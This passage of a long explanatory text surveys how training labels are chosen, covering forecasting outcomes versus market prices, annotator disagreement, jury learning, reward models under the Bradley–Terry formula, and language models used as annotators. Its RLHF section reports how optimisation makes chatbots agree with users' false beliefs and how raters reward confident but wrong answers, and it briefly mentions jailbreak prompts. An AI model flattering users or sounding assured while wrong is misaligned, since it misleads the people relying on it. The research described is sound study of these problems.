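In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested both kinds of training on small language models, starting with a simulation. Levy gave one copy of a model arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, and rewarded it for getting close to the answer. For another copy, Levy replaced each answer with a random result, so an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75% of the time. The second averaged about 65% over several runs, no better than a copy rewarded only for formatting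 its answers correctly.

Levy trained models of three sizes on the market prices of 512 Polymarket questions. The models' average cross-entropy against those prices fell to between 0.31 and 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained on results from two other forecasting sites ended up answering 50% to every question.

The models trained on market prices did better, but Levy scored the models against market prices, so a model that copied the market's mistakes wasn't penalized. The models trained on results also had a harder task, because they had to look up information on Wikipedia while the others received a news summary.

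In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that a flaw in the training method weakened the outcome-based results. The method generates several forecasts for each question, subtracts the average reward from each forecast's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation, and reinforces the forecasts that scored above average. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. By the Brier score, the forecast of 100% is better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so 90% is the better forecast on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equally large. Because the forecast of 100% gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, the model becomes overconfident, much as it would if it trained on majority labels. This doesn't explain why Levy's models settled on 50%, but it shows how a training method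 can cause errors even when the labels are good. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains a language model on resolved events, but its method subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

Outcome training has since worked much better. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The model learned to search for its own evidence, limited to material published before each question's cut-off date. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, it practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score (0.254 to 0.256), but cost about a twentieth as much to run. Its lead over the frontier models was largest on questions where the market was undecided, which is where copying the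 market price would have been least useful.

So Levy's failure probably came more from small models, few questions and the training method than from training on outcomes. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on prices and another on results for the same questions, then score both against results.

Developers can also combine outcomes with judgments. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether company mergers will succeed. Training only on final results made its forecasts overconfident, especially for deals far from completion. The researchers therefore blended each result with the probability implied by market prices a week later. The market's share of the target is 30% when companies announce a deal and shrinks to zero as the deal nears its end. If market prices implied a 10% chance of collapse and the deal then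 collapsed, the target probability of collapse at announcement would be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 10% = 73%.

Training on outcomes can also reward bad reasoning, because a model can often answer a yes/no question correctly for no good reason. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single result can teach a model to produce arguments that merely rationalise it. An expert who read the argument might notice this, but the outcome label contains no information about the reasoning.

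The choice between prices and results also matters for testing. Some benchmarks score forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a system can get a perfect score on these by finding the crowd's current forecast online and copying it. Yet forecasters can do better than the crowd. In a 2024 comparison that Lee and colleagues report, top human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, while the median forecast from members of the public scored 0.121 (lower is better).

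### Choosing between an outcome and an expert

Choosing between expert judgments and recorded outcomes means weighing the experts' shared error against the outcomes' random error. Suppose experts overestimate the chance of a type of event by five percentage points. The squared error of their average judgment is at least 0.05², or 0.0025, however many experts there are. A model that averages the outcomes of $n$ similar events with a true probability of 60% has an expected squared error of (0.6 × 0.4)/$n$, or 0.24/$n$. The outcomes become the better target once there are more than 96 such events. This threshold falls to 24 events if the experts are off by ten points and rises to 600 if they are off by two.

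This calculation assumes that the outcome measures the right thing and that the recorded cases resemble those the model will be used on. If the outcome measures the wrong thing, as with health costs, it has a shared error that more cases won't remove. Expert labels are then better if the experts' shared error is smaller. They are also better where outcomes are missing for a whole class of people, or where treatment has changed most outcomes, provided the experts can see what matters. Where experts overlook the deciding signs, as they may in knee X-rays, training on an imperfect outcome can still work better.

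An organisation can use different kinds of label for different cases. At the child-abuse hotline, the existing model predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. This outcome misses children who are at risk but can be helped at home. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the hotline workers' decisions as labels for cases where the workers seemed to agree, and the foster-care outcome for the rest.

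Only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers had to infer whether workers would agree. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, then checked whether each confident prediction depended on the past decisions of many workers or a few. The combined labels significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the foster-care outcome had missed.

The method also provides labels for calls that workers always dismiss, which have no recorded outcomes and can't gain them through reweighting. But a shared error would be hardest to detect in these calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the recorded data alone can't rule this out. The agency could estimate how often these dismissals are wrong by investigating a small random sample of them.

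## Preference ratings and judgments with no single right answer

No later event will show whether a comment was offensive or which of two chatbot answers was better. Models for these questions can be trained only on people's judgments, which often conflict.

Suppose ten people judge the comment "Typical boomer logic". Six call it acceptable and four call it toxic. One of the four clicked the wrong button. Another finds the comment rude, but the instructions didn't explain whether rudeness counts as toxic. The remaining two are in their seventies and feel insulted. More labels would cancel out the misclick, and clearer instructions would settle whether rudeness counts, but neither would show that the two older people are mistaken. For them, the majority label "acceptable" is other people's opinion rather than the truth with the errors removed.

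Real data rarely include the reasons annotators disagree. Asking people the same question twice exposes slips, because slips tend not to recur. But someone who disagrees with the majority both times may have different values or may be consistently wrong. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) lists separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

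### Keeping the disagreement

Cabitza and colleagues argue for perspectivism, the view that projects should treat disagreement as information instead of removing it. In the weak version, a project gathers many people's views but still settles on one label per item, while in the strong version it keeps all the labels through training and testing.

They apply this to medicine as well as to matters of taste. In one study they describe, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Agreement was fairly good (alpha = 0.76), but no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, raters matched the majority less than half the time on average, so the majority label represented hardly anyone's judgments. The emotion study supports perspectivism better, because a radiologist who differs from the majority on 11% of images may just be wrong about some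 of them.

Strong perspectivism costs more because each item needs several annotators. It also makes testing harder because there is no single answer to score against. But when scoring uses the majority label, a model can pass even if it ignores the minority altogether.

The main objection to training on label distributions is that many systems have to make one decision. A website removes a comment or leaves it up, and a student gets one grade. Such a model can report that 40% of people would call a comment toxic, but someone still has to decide whether 40% is enough, and the figure doesn't show who those people are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) accepts that no classifier can satisfy everyone, and argues that developers should therefore choose openly whose opinions the classifier follows.

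### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the user chooses whose ratings determine the model's output. The model first learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment. The user then describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom four must be over 65. The software picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result and how much the results varied. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

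Jury learning predicts each person's label separately, as did the network that modelled 31 eye doctors. That network used other doctors' grades to learn how much weight to give each doctor. In jury learning, the user chooses the weights, because data cannot determine whose sense of offence should count.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The table shows how far predictions were from individual annotators' ratings of new comments.

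| Information the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the annotator's demographic groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and the annotator's identity | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual annotator, so demographic groups are a poor substitute for a person's own past ratings. The comment-only model was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the full model.

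The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the original pool's share of non-white members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. These juries reached a different decision from a standard classifier on 14% of comments. Some of those changes may come from the more accurate model rather than the new juries. Nobody can score the changes as right or wrong, because the moderators were choosing the standard as well as the jury.

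Giving users this choice also lets them pick a jury that will reach the verdict they already want. The jurors' votes are only a model's predictions. Taking the median protects against a few bad predictions, but Gordon and colleagues note that it works less well against errors that affect most jurors.

### Labels that answer a different question

Annotators can also seem to disagree with a decision because the project asked them a different question. A school that bans sugary meals might ask annotators whether each meal is high in sugar, then train a model to report every "yes" as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the meal breaks the rule.

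The researchers wrote rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each banning three features. One group marked which of these features each item had without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of the three. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, with labels from 20 people in each group.

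The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should be equivalent. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the annotators who gave factual labels what kind of judgment their answers would inform did not remove the difference.

Small differences on each feature can add up, because any one of the three features is enough for a violation. If people independently mark each borderline feature 20% of the time, 49% of their answers imply a violation. If they mark each one 15% of the time, 39% of their answers do.

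Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer is a verdict because a wrong verdict is more likely than a wrong description to harm someone. They did not test this explanation directly.

Models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations when compared with the second group's verdicts. They lost about as much accuracy as they would from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. If the goal is to predict verdicts, this difference is an error that the factual labels share. An organisation that wants its rules applied literally might prefer the factual labels, so it needs to decide which question to ask annotators before it collects labels.

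### How a reward model learns from comparisons

It is hard to write down what makes a chatbot's answer good, but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how developers use such choices. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score $r$. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

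$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by one point, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the cross-entropy between these predictions and the annotators' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

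The reward model has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave it out. Most users then have a few lines less to read, but some low-income students never learn about a grant that could help them afford college.

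### When a compromise beats the majority's favourite

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

The proof considers one prompt, with unlimited comparisons between all pairs of answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the best fit, a small change to $r_a$ cannot lower the loss, so its slope must be zero. The slope is the difference between the wins that the model predicts for $a$ and the wins that $a$ actually gets, which means that

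$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$$

The right side is the Borda count. If a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as half a win on both sides, the left side becomes the same function of the score for every answer. That function always increases with the score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

The result can differ from the majority's choice. In a case adapted from their paper, ten people compare three replies to a request for a joke:

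| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sharp joke | Mild joke | No joke |
| 3 | Mild joke | No joke | Sharp joke |
| 1 | No joke | Mild joke | Sharp joke |

Six out of ten people rank the sharp joke first. It wins 6 comparisons against the mild joke and 6 against no joke, for a total of 12. The mild joke wins 4 against the sharp joke and 9 against no joke, for a total of 13, so it receives the highest score. The next table compares people's choices with the fitted reward model's probabilities.

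| Comparison | Share of people | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke preferred to mild joke | 60% | 46% |
| Sharp joke preferred to no joke | 60% | 74% |
| Mild joke preferred to no joke | 90% | 76% |

The model matches each answer's total but mispredicts every individual comparison, and it reverses the majority's preference between the two jokes. More data from the same people would not help, because no set of single scores can reproduce all three percentages.

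The winner also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Without the "no joke" reply, the sharp joke would win by six votes to four. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which three out of five people name blue as their favourite colour, but red gets a higher Borda count because nobody ranks it last.

Merging the labels before training changes the winner again. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the sharp joke wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, and write that many prominent projects merge their labels this way. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore determine which answer a chatbot learns to give.

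The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Whether this is good depends on how strongly people feel. If the six people love the sharp joke and the other four slightly dislike it, the sharp joke gives more satisfaction overall. If the four find it deeply hurtful, the mild joke is probably better. Both situations can produce the same choices, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from such comparisons.

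Pooling does less harm when people differ only by random variation. If each person's opinion of an answer is that answer's average value plus independent noise, and the noise is similar for all answers, the reward model ranks answers by average value. That assumption fails for the Pell Grant, where one group has much more at stake than the other.

### Other ways to combine preferences

Inconsistent choices can give developers some information about how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows this for cases where each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who barely prefers an answer then picks it only slightly more than half the time, while someone who strongly prefers it picks it almost always. Halpern and colleagues also describe research in which two comparisons from each person, instead of one, were enough to identify the groups in the population,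 under some assumptions about their preferences.

Another option is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with nothing in the data to show which was which. They tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When they used the low end of the new model's range as the score, the figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A harmful answer can look good by one standard and terrible by the other, so the low end of its range is very low.

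This kind of caution gives more weight to whoever objects most, which works well for dangerous instructions but would also rule out the sharp joke. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it varies among several answers. But if one answer beats each of the others, as the sharp joke does here, it always gives that answer, even though four in ten people like it least.

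### Raters trust confident answers

Preference ratings also contain plain mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is funny, but not about whether a date is correct. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines how well ratings of language models' answers reflect factual errors.

In one study, a group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresented information from the prompt lowered it much less.

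In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write in different styles, including cautious and assertive ones, and hid these instructions from the workers. The researchers also checked some of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused.

| Style | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
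| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. The researchers' figures are based on about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the small difference between their last two styles could be chance. The difference between the crowd and the researchers on assertive answers is much larger, at 22 percentage points. If most crowd workers trust a confident tone, they are making the same error.

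Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although better answers may sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of rated quality. This is weak evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differed in many other ways.

### Why optimisation enlarges a shared error

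A reward model that copies its raters' shared error is only as biased as they are, but a chatbot trained to get high scores from it can become far more biased, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the raters overvalue.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the ideal case, RLHF changes the chatbot's original probability for each answer $y$ as follows:

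$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than answers that correct the user. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation.

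| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. Averaging more ratings would leave the gap at 0.5, while stronger optimisation makes the chatbot act on a mild preference almost every time.

Optimisation amplifies good preferences and differences of taste in the same way. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would fall from 20% to 0.2% at a strength of 10. The mild joke scores only about 0.15 higher than the sharp joke, but at a strength of 20, a chatbot that originally told both equally often would choose the mild one in about 95% of those cases. The majority, who prefer the sharp joke, would hardly ever get it.

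The effect also depends on how the chatbot behaved before this training. If it almost never agreed with a particular false belief, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce, so moderate optimisation changes little.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

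They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

These tests don't prove that the raters caused the problem, since a reward model can also make mistakes. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for whether the answer is true. The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief, but they haven't tested this.

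They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20% however strong the optimisation is. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Developers also have to know that the bias exists, which they could not learn from the preference ratings alone.

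## Language models used in place of human annotators

Many projects now give a language model the instructions and items they would once have given to people, then use its labels to train other models or grade chatbots' answers. The labeling model could behave like a typical annotator, like the majority of the annotator pool, or like an expert. A typical annotator makes both random and shared errors. The majority answer of a large pool contains mostly shared errors, and an expert should make fewer errors of both kinds.

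Most researchers judge a language-model annotator by how often it agrees with people, but agreement is a poor way to tell whether a model answers like a typical annotator, gives the correct answer, or copies the majority. In the thousand made-up cases from the first section, two typical annotators agree on 66% of cases. A model that was right on every case would agree with a typical annotator on 70% of them, and a model that always gave the majority's answer would agree on 78%. Judged by agreement, the model that copies the majority would look best, although it would be wrong on 200 cases.

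### Fourteen political science tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared models with people on tasks from 14 published political science studies. They took 100 texts and one yes/no question from each study, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labelled every text themselves, without a practice round or any discussion. Thirteen language models received the same instructions.

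Agreement among the coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others.

| Tasks | Agreement between coders | Agreement between a model and the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

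The models agreed better with the coders' majority label than with individual coders, by about 0.08 on average. A typical annotator would also agree better with the majority label, because it contains less random error, so this gap doesn't show that the models behave like the majority. Taking the majority of the models' labels raised agreement with individual coders by a similar amount, 0.07, so each model also seems to make some errors of its own.

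The models matched human coders less often on texts that the coders themselves disagreed about. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders gave a text the same label, and 66% when those two disagreed. If two coders disagree on a yes/no question, the third coder's label is the majority label, so the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of those texts.

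A typical annotator could produce that figure, and so could a model that always gives the majority's answer. If people in general would split 80 to 20 on each of those texts, a fourth coder would agree with the majority of the three coders 68% of the time. If they would split 70 to 30, a model that always gave the wider public's majority answer would agree with that coder majority 70% of the time.

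The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. The workers agreed with the coders much less than the models did, so a project that would otherwise hire crowd workers has more to gain from using a model than a project with careful coders.

The best models looked more like experts on one additional task, which was to sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories using a detailed codebook. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original project's labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three PhD students. But the dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

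### Ambiguity or shared error

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that some texts and instructions are ambiguous. On this view, people and models disagree about the same texts because more than one label is defensible, so a model that differs from a coder isn't necessarily wrong.

The same pattern would appear if the difficult texts had right answers that people and models both tend to miss. For example, half the coders and half the models might lack the background to understand a condition in a government loan. The project should then find someone with that background instead of accepting both labels.

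To check this, the researchers asked five specialists to label texts from two of the tasks. The texts were the ten from each task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

| Labels compared | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two coders | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| A coder and a model | 96% | 58% |
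| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |

If specialists knew the right answers to the contested texts, they should have agreed with one another. They agreed only 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance, which supports the explanation that the texts are ambiguous. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists who discussed their disagreements usually resolved those about fractures but not those about nodules. The specialists worked alone, so having them discuss the contested texts could show whether their disagreements can be resolved.

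The researchers also rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the coders. So unclear instructions had caused much of the disagreement on that task. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the new labels are better. As the researchers point out, counting every unclear text as "no" can raise agreement while making the labels a worse measure of the concept.

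Neither result rules out that models and coders make the same mistakes on texts where everyone agrees. On the texts that were easiest for the models, they matched the coders 96% of the time and the specialists only 90%. Shared mistakes could explain this gap, but so could chance, since there were only 20 texts and the specialists sometimes disagreed with each other.

A better test would use a random sample that includes unanimous texts. Specialists would label each text independently and then discuss their disagreements. If they settled on one label and it differed from the majority's, the cause would be shared error, but if they stayed divided, the cause would be ambiguity. The project could also use this sample to correct totals calculated from the model's labels.

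Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a small random sample, then review texts on which several models disagree. Reviewing these texts is an efficient way to find unclear instructions, but it would miss any mistake that all the models make.

### Experts and crowds with different majorities

A model that behaves like "the majority" must match the majority of some particular group. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these pairs, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and their labels differed 23.6% of the time if ties count as a separate label.

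Over the whole dataset, the groups pick opposite winners for between 2.5% and 29.8% of pairs, depending on how one breaks ties within each group. The two experts who judged a pair disagreed half the time, so their labels aren't a reliable standard either.

These differences can disappear in averages. Both groups' labels ranked the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order, but Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range of scores, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so a stable ranking should do little to reassure someone training one.

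Jha then asked three open-weight models to judge a sample of 2,500 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The agreement figures cover only pairs on which the model gave the same verdict both times.

| Model | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Reversed its verdict when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
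| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three models agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included every pair, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them could be due to chance.

The cause is unknown. Jha first suspected random error in the labels, but withdrew that explanation because it would mean a larger gap for more consistent models, and the most consistent model had the smallest gap. Developers may have trained these models on preferences from paid crowd workers, but Jha could not test this without a record of the training data. Whatever the cause, developers who report how often a model agrees with humans should also report who those humans were.

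### Replacing one label at a time

Even good human annotators sometimes disagree with other people, so a model's agreement score needs a human score for comparison. The Alternative Annotator Test, or Alt-Test, sets aside each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators as well as that person does, within a chosen margin. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators. But the Alt-Test works only if the same people have labelled all the items, and crowd workers often label just a few each.

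Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a version that needs only several human labels per item and doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the labelled items, allowing the same item to appear more than once.
2. Pick three human labels at random for each item, and calculate their agreement across the sample. Call this $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and calculate the agreement again. Call this $R_m$.
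4. Allow disagreement to rise by up to a tenth, by calculating $R_m - R_h + 0.1(1 - R_h)$.
5. Repeat these steps a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If people's agreement is 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement after the replacement must stay above 0.56. If people's agreement is 0.90, agreement after the replacement must stay above 0.89.

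The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95. Models that passed with 300 items could often pass with about 100.

The result depended heavily on the dataset. Every model passed on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets. On one of those four, a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and it fell to at most 0.61 when a model's label replaced one of theirs.

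In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose after the replacement, so the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. Swapping in another typical annotator would leave agreement unchanged on average. These models therefore behaved more like the majority, or like experts, than like a typical annotator.

The images in CIFAR-10H also have official labels, so the researchers could compare passing with accuracy. Human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

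### A pass does not rule out shared error

Agreement is a good guide to accuracy on CIFAR images, because people seldom agree on a wrong label for them, but it is a poor guide on the thousand made-up cases. The table assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common, that annotators err equally often in both directions, and that the sample is very large. Under these assumptions, people's agreement is 0.32, so a model passes if agreement stays above about 0.25.

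| Model | Accuracy | Agreement after the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes errors like a typical annotator | 70% | 0.32 | Pass |
| Always gives the majority's answer | 80% | 0.48 | Pass |
| Always right | 100% | 0.37 | Pass |
| Right on every deceptive case and 70% of ordinary ones | 76% | 0.18 | Fail |

The model in the last row is more accurate than a typical annotator but fails the test because it avoids the mistakes that annotators share. The model that copies the majority gets the highest agreement even though it is wrong on every deceptive case. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

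The test has the same effect when people hold different opinions. In one simulation, the annotators came from a larger and a smaller group, each with its own right answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

Anyone who wants a model to represent every group can run the test within each one. The researchers did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed on the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The researchers also propose a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much, because such a model hides differences between people.

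Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with disagreement. In simulations, even a model that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs. Developers often want to automate such judgments.

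### Asking the same model again

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer is more like asking one annotator the same question on different days than asking a panel of annotators, so the vote keeps any error the model makes most of the time.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how individual Americans voted in three presidential elections. Each prompt described a survey respondent's age, gender, race, education, ideology and interest in politics. The researchers ran each prompt five times and compared the predictions with the vote that respondent reported.

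Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. It was right for about 85% of them in 2020, but it put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all five runs for 84–90% of respondents. For both models, taking the majority answer from five runs made no statistically significant difference to the largest error among racial and ethnic groups.

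Changing the information in the prompt helped more. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the prompt, Claude's largest error for men or women fell by 42%, with almost no change in accuracy. Leaving out race increased the errors for racial groups, so removing personal details does not always help.

Rewording a prompt produces more variation in a model's labels than repeating it, so a majority vote has more variation to average out. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of the same instructions for sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording. Two single prompts gave the same label about 71% of the time, while two majority votes, each over ten prompts, gave the same label about 95% of the time. Voting improved accuracy by only about 9%.

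Another task was to rate political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Changing the prompt's wording made little difference to how close the models' ratings were to the correct ones, and the models gave the exact rating only about 30% of the time. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", and a vote over prompts can do little to correct it. Both models were small and are now old, so newer ones may depend less on wording.

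Repeated runs can also make a model look more reliable than it is if the rest of the setup stays fixed. Jha asked one model for the same judgments in two output formats, a structured record and a single digit. The verdicts matched on only 47% of pairs, a discrepancy that ten runs in either format alone would not have revealed.

Variation between a model's runs sometimes helps identify texts on which coders disagree. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the coders, but on only 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so its stable answers gave almost no indication of which texts were contested.

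Combining different models can remove more error, but only if their mistakes differ. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, combined several judges of dialogue and improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30% over single judges. They used human ratings to learn how to combine the scores, so some of the gain may come from those ratings rather than the extra judges.

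### When the target is expert judgment

For some tasks, matching a typical person would be little use. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

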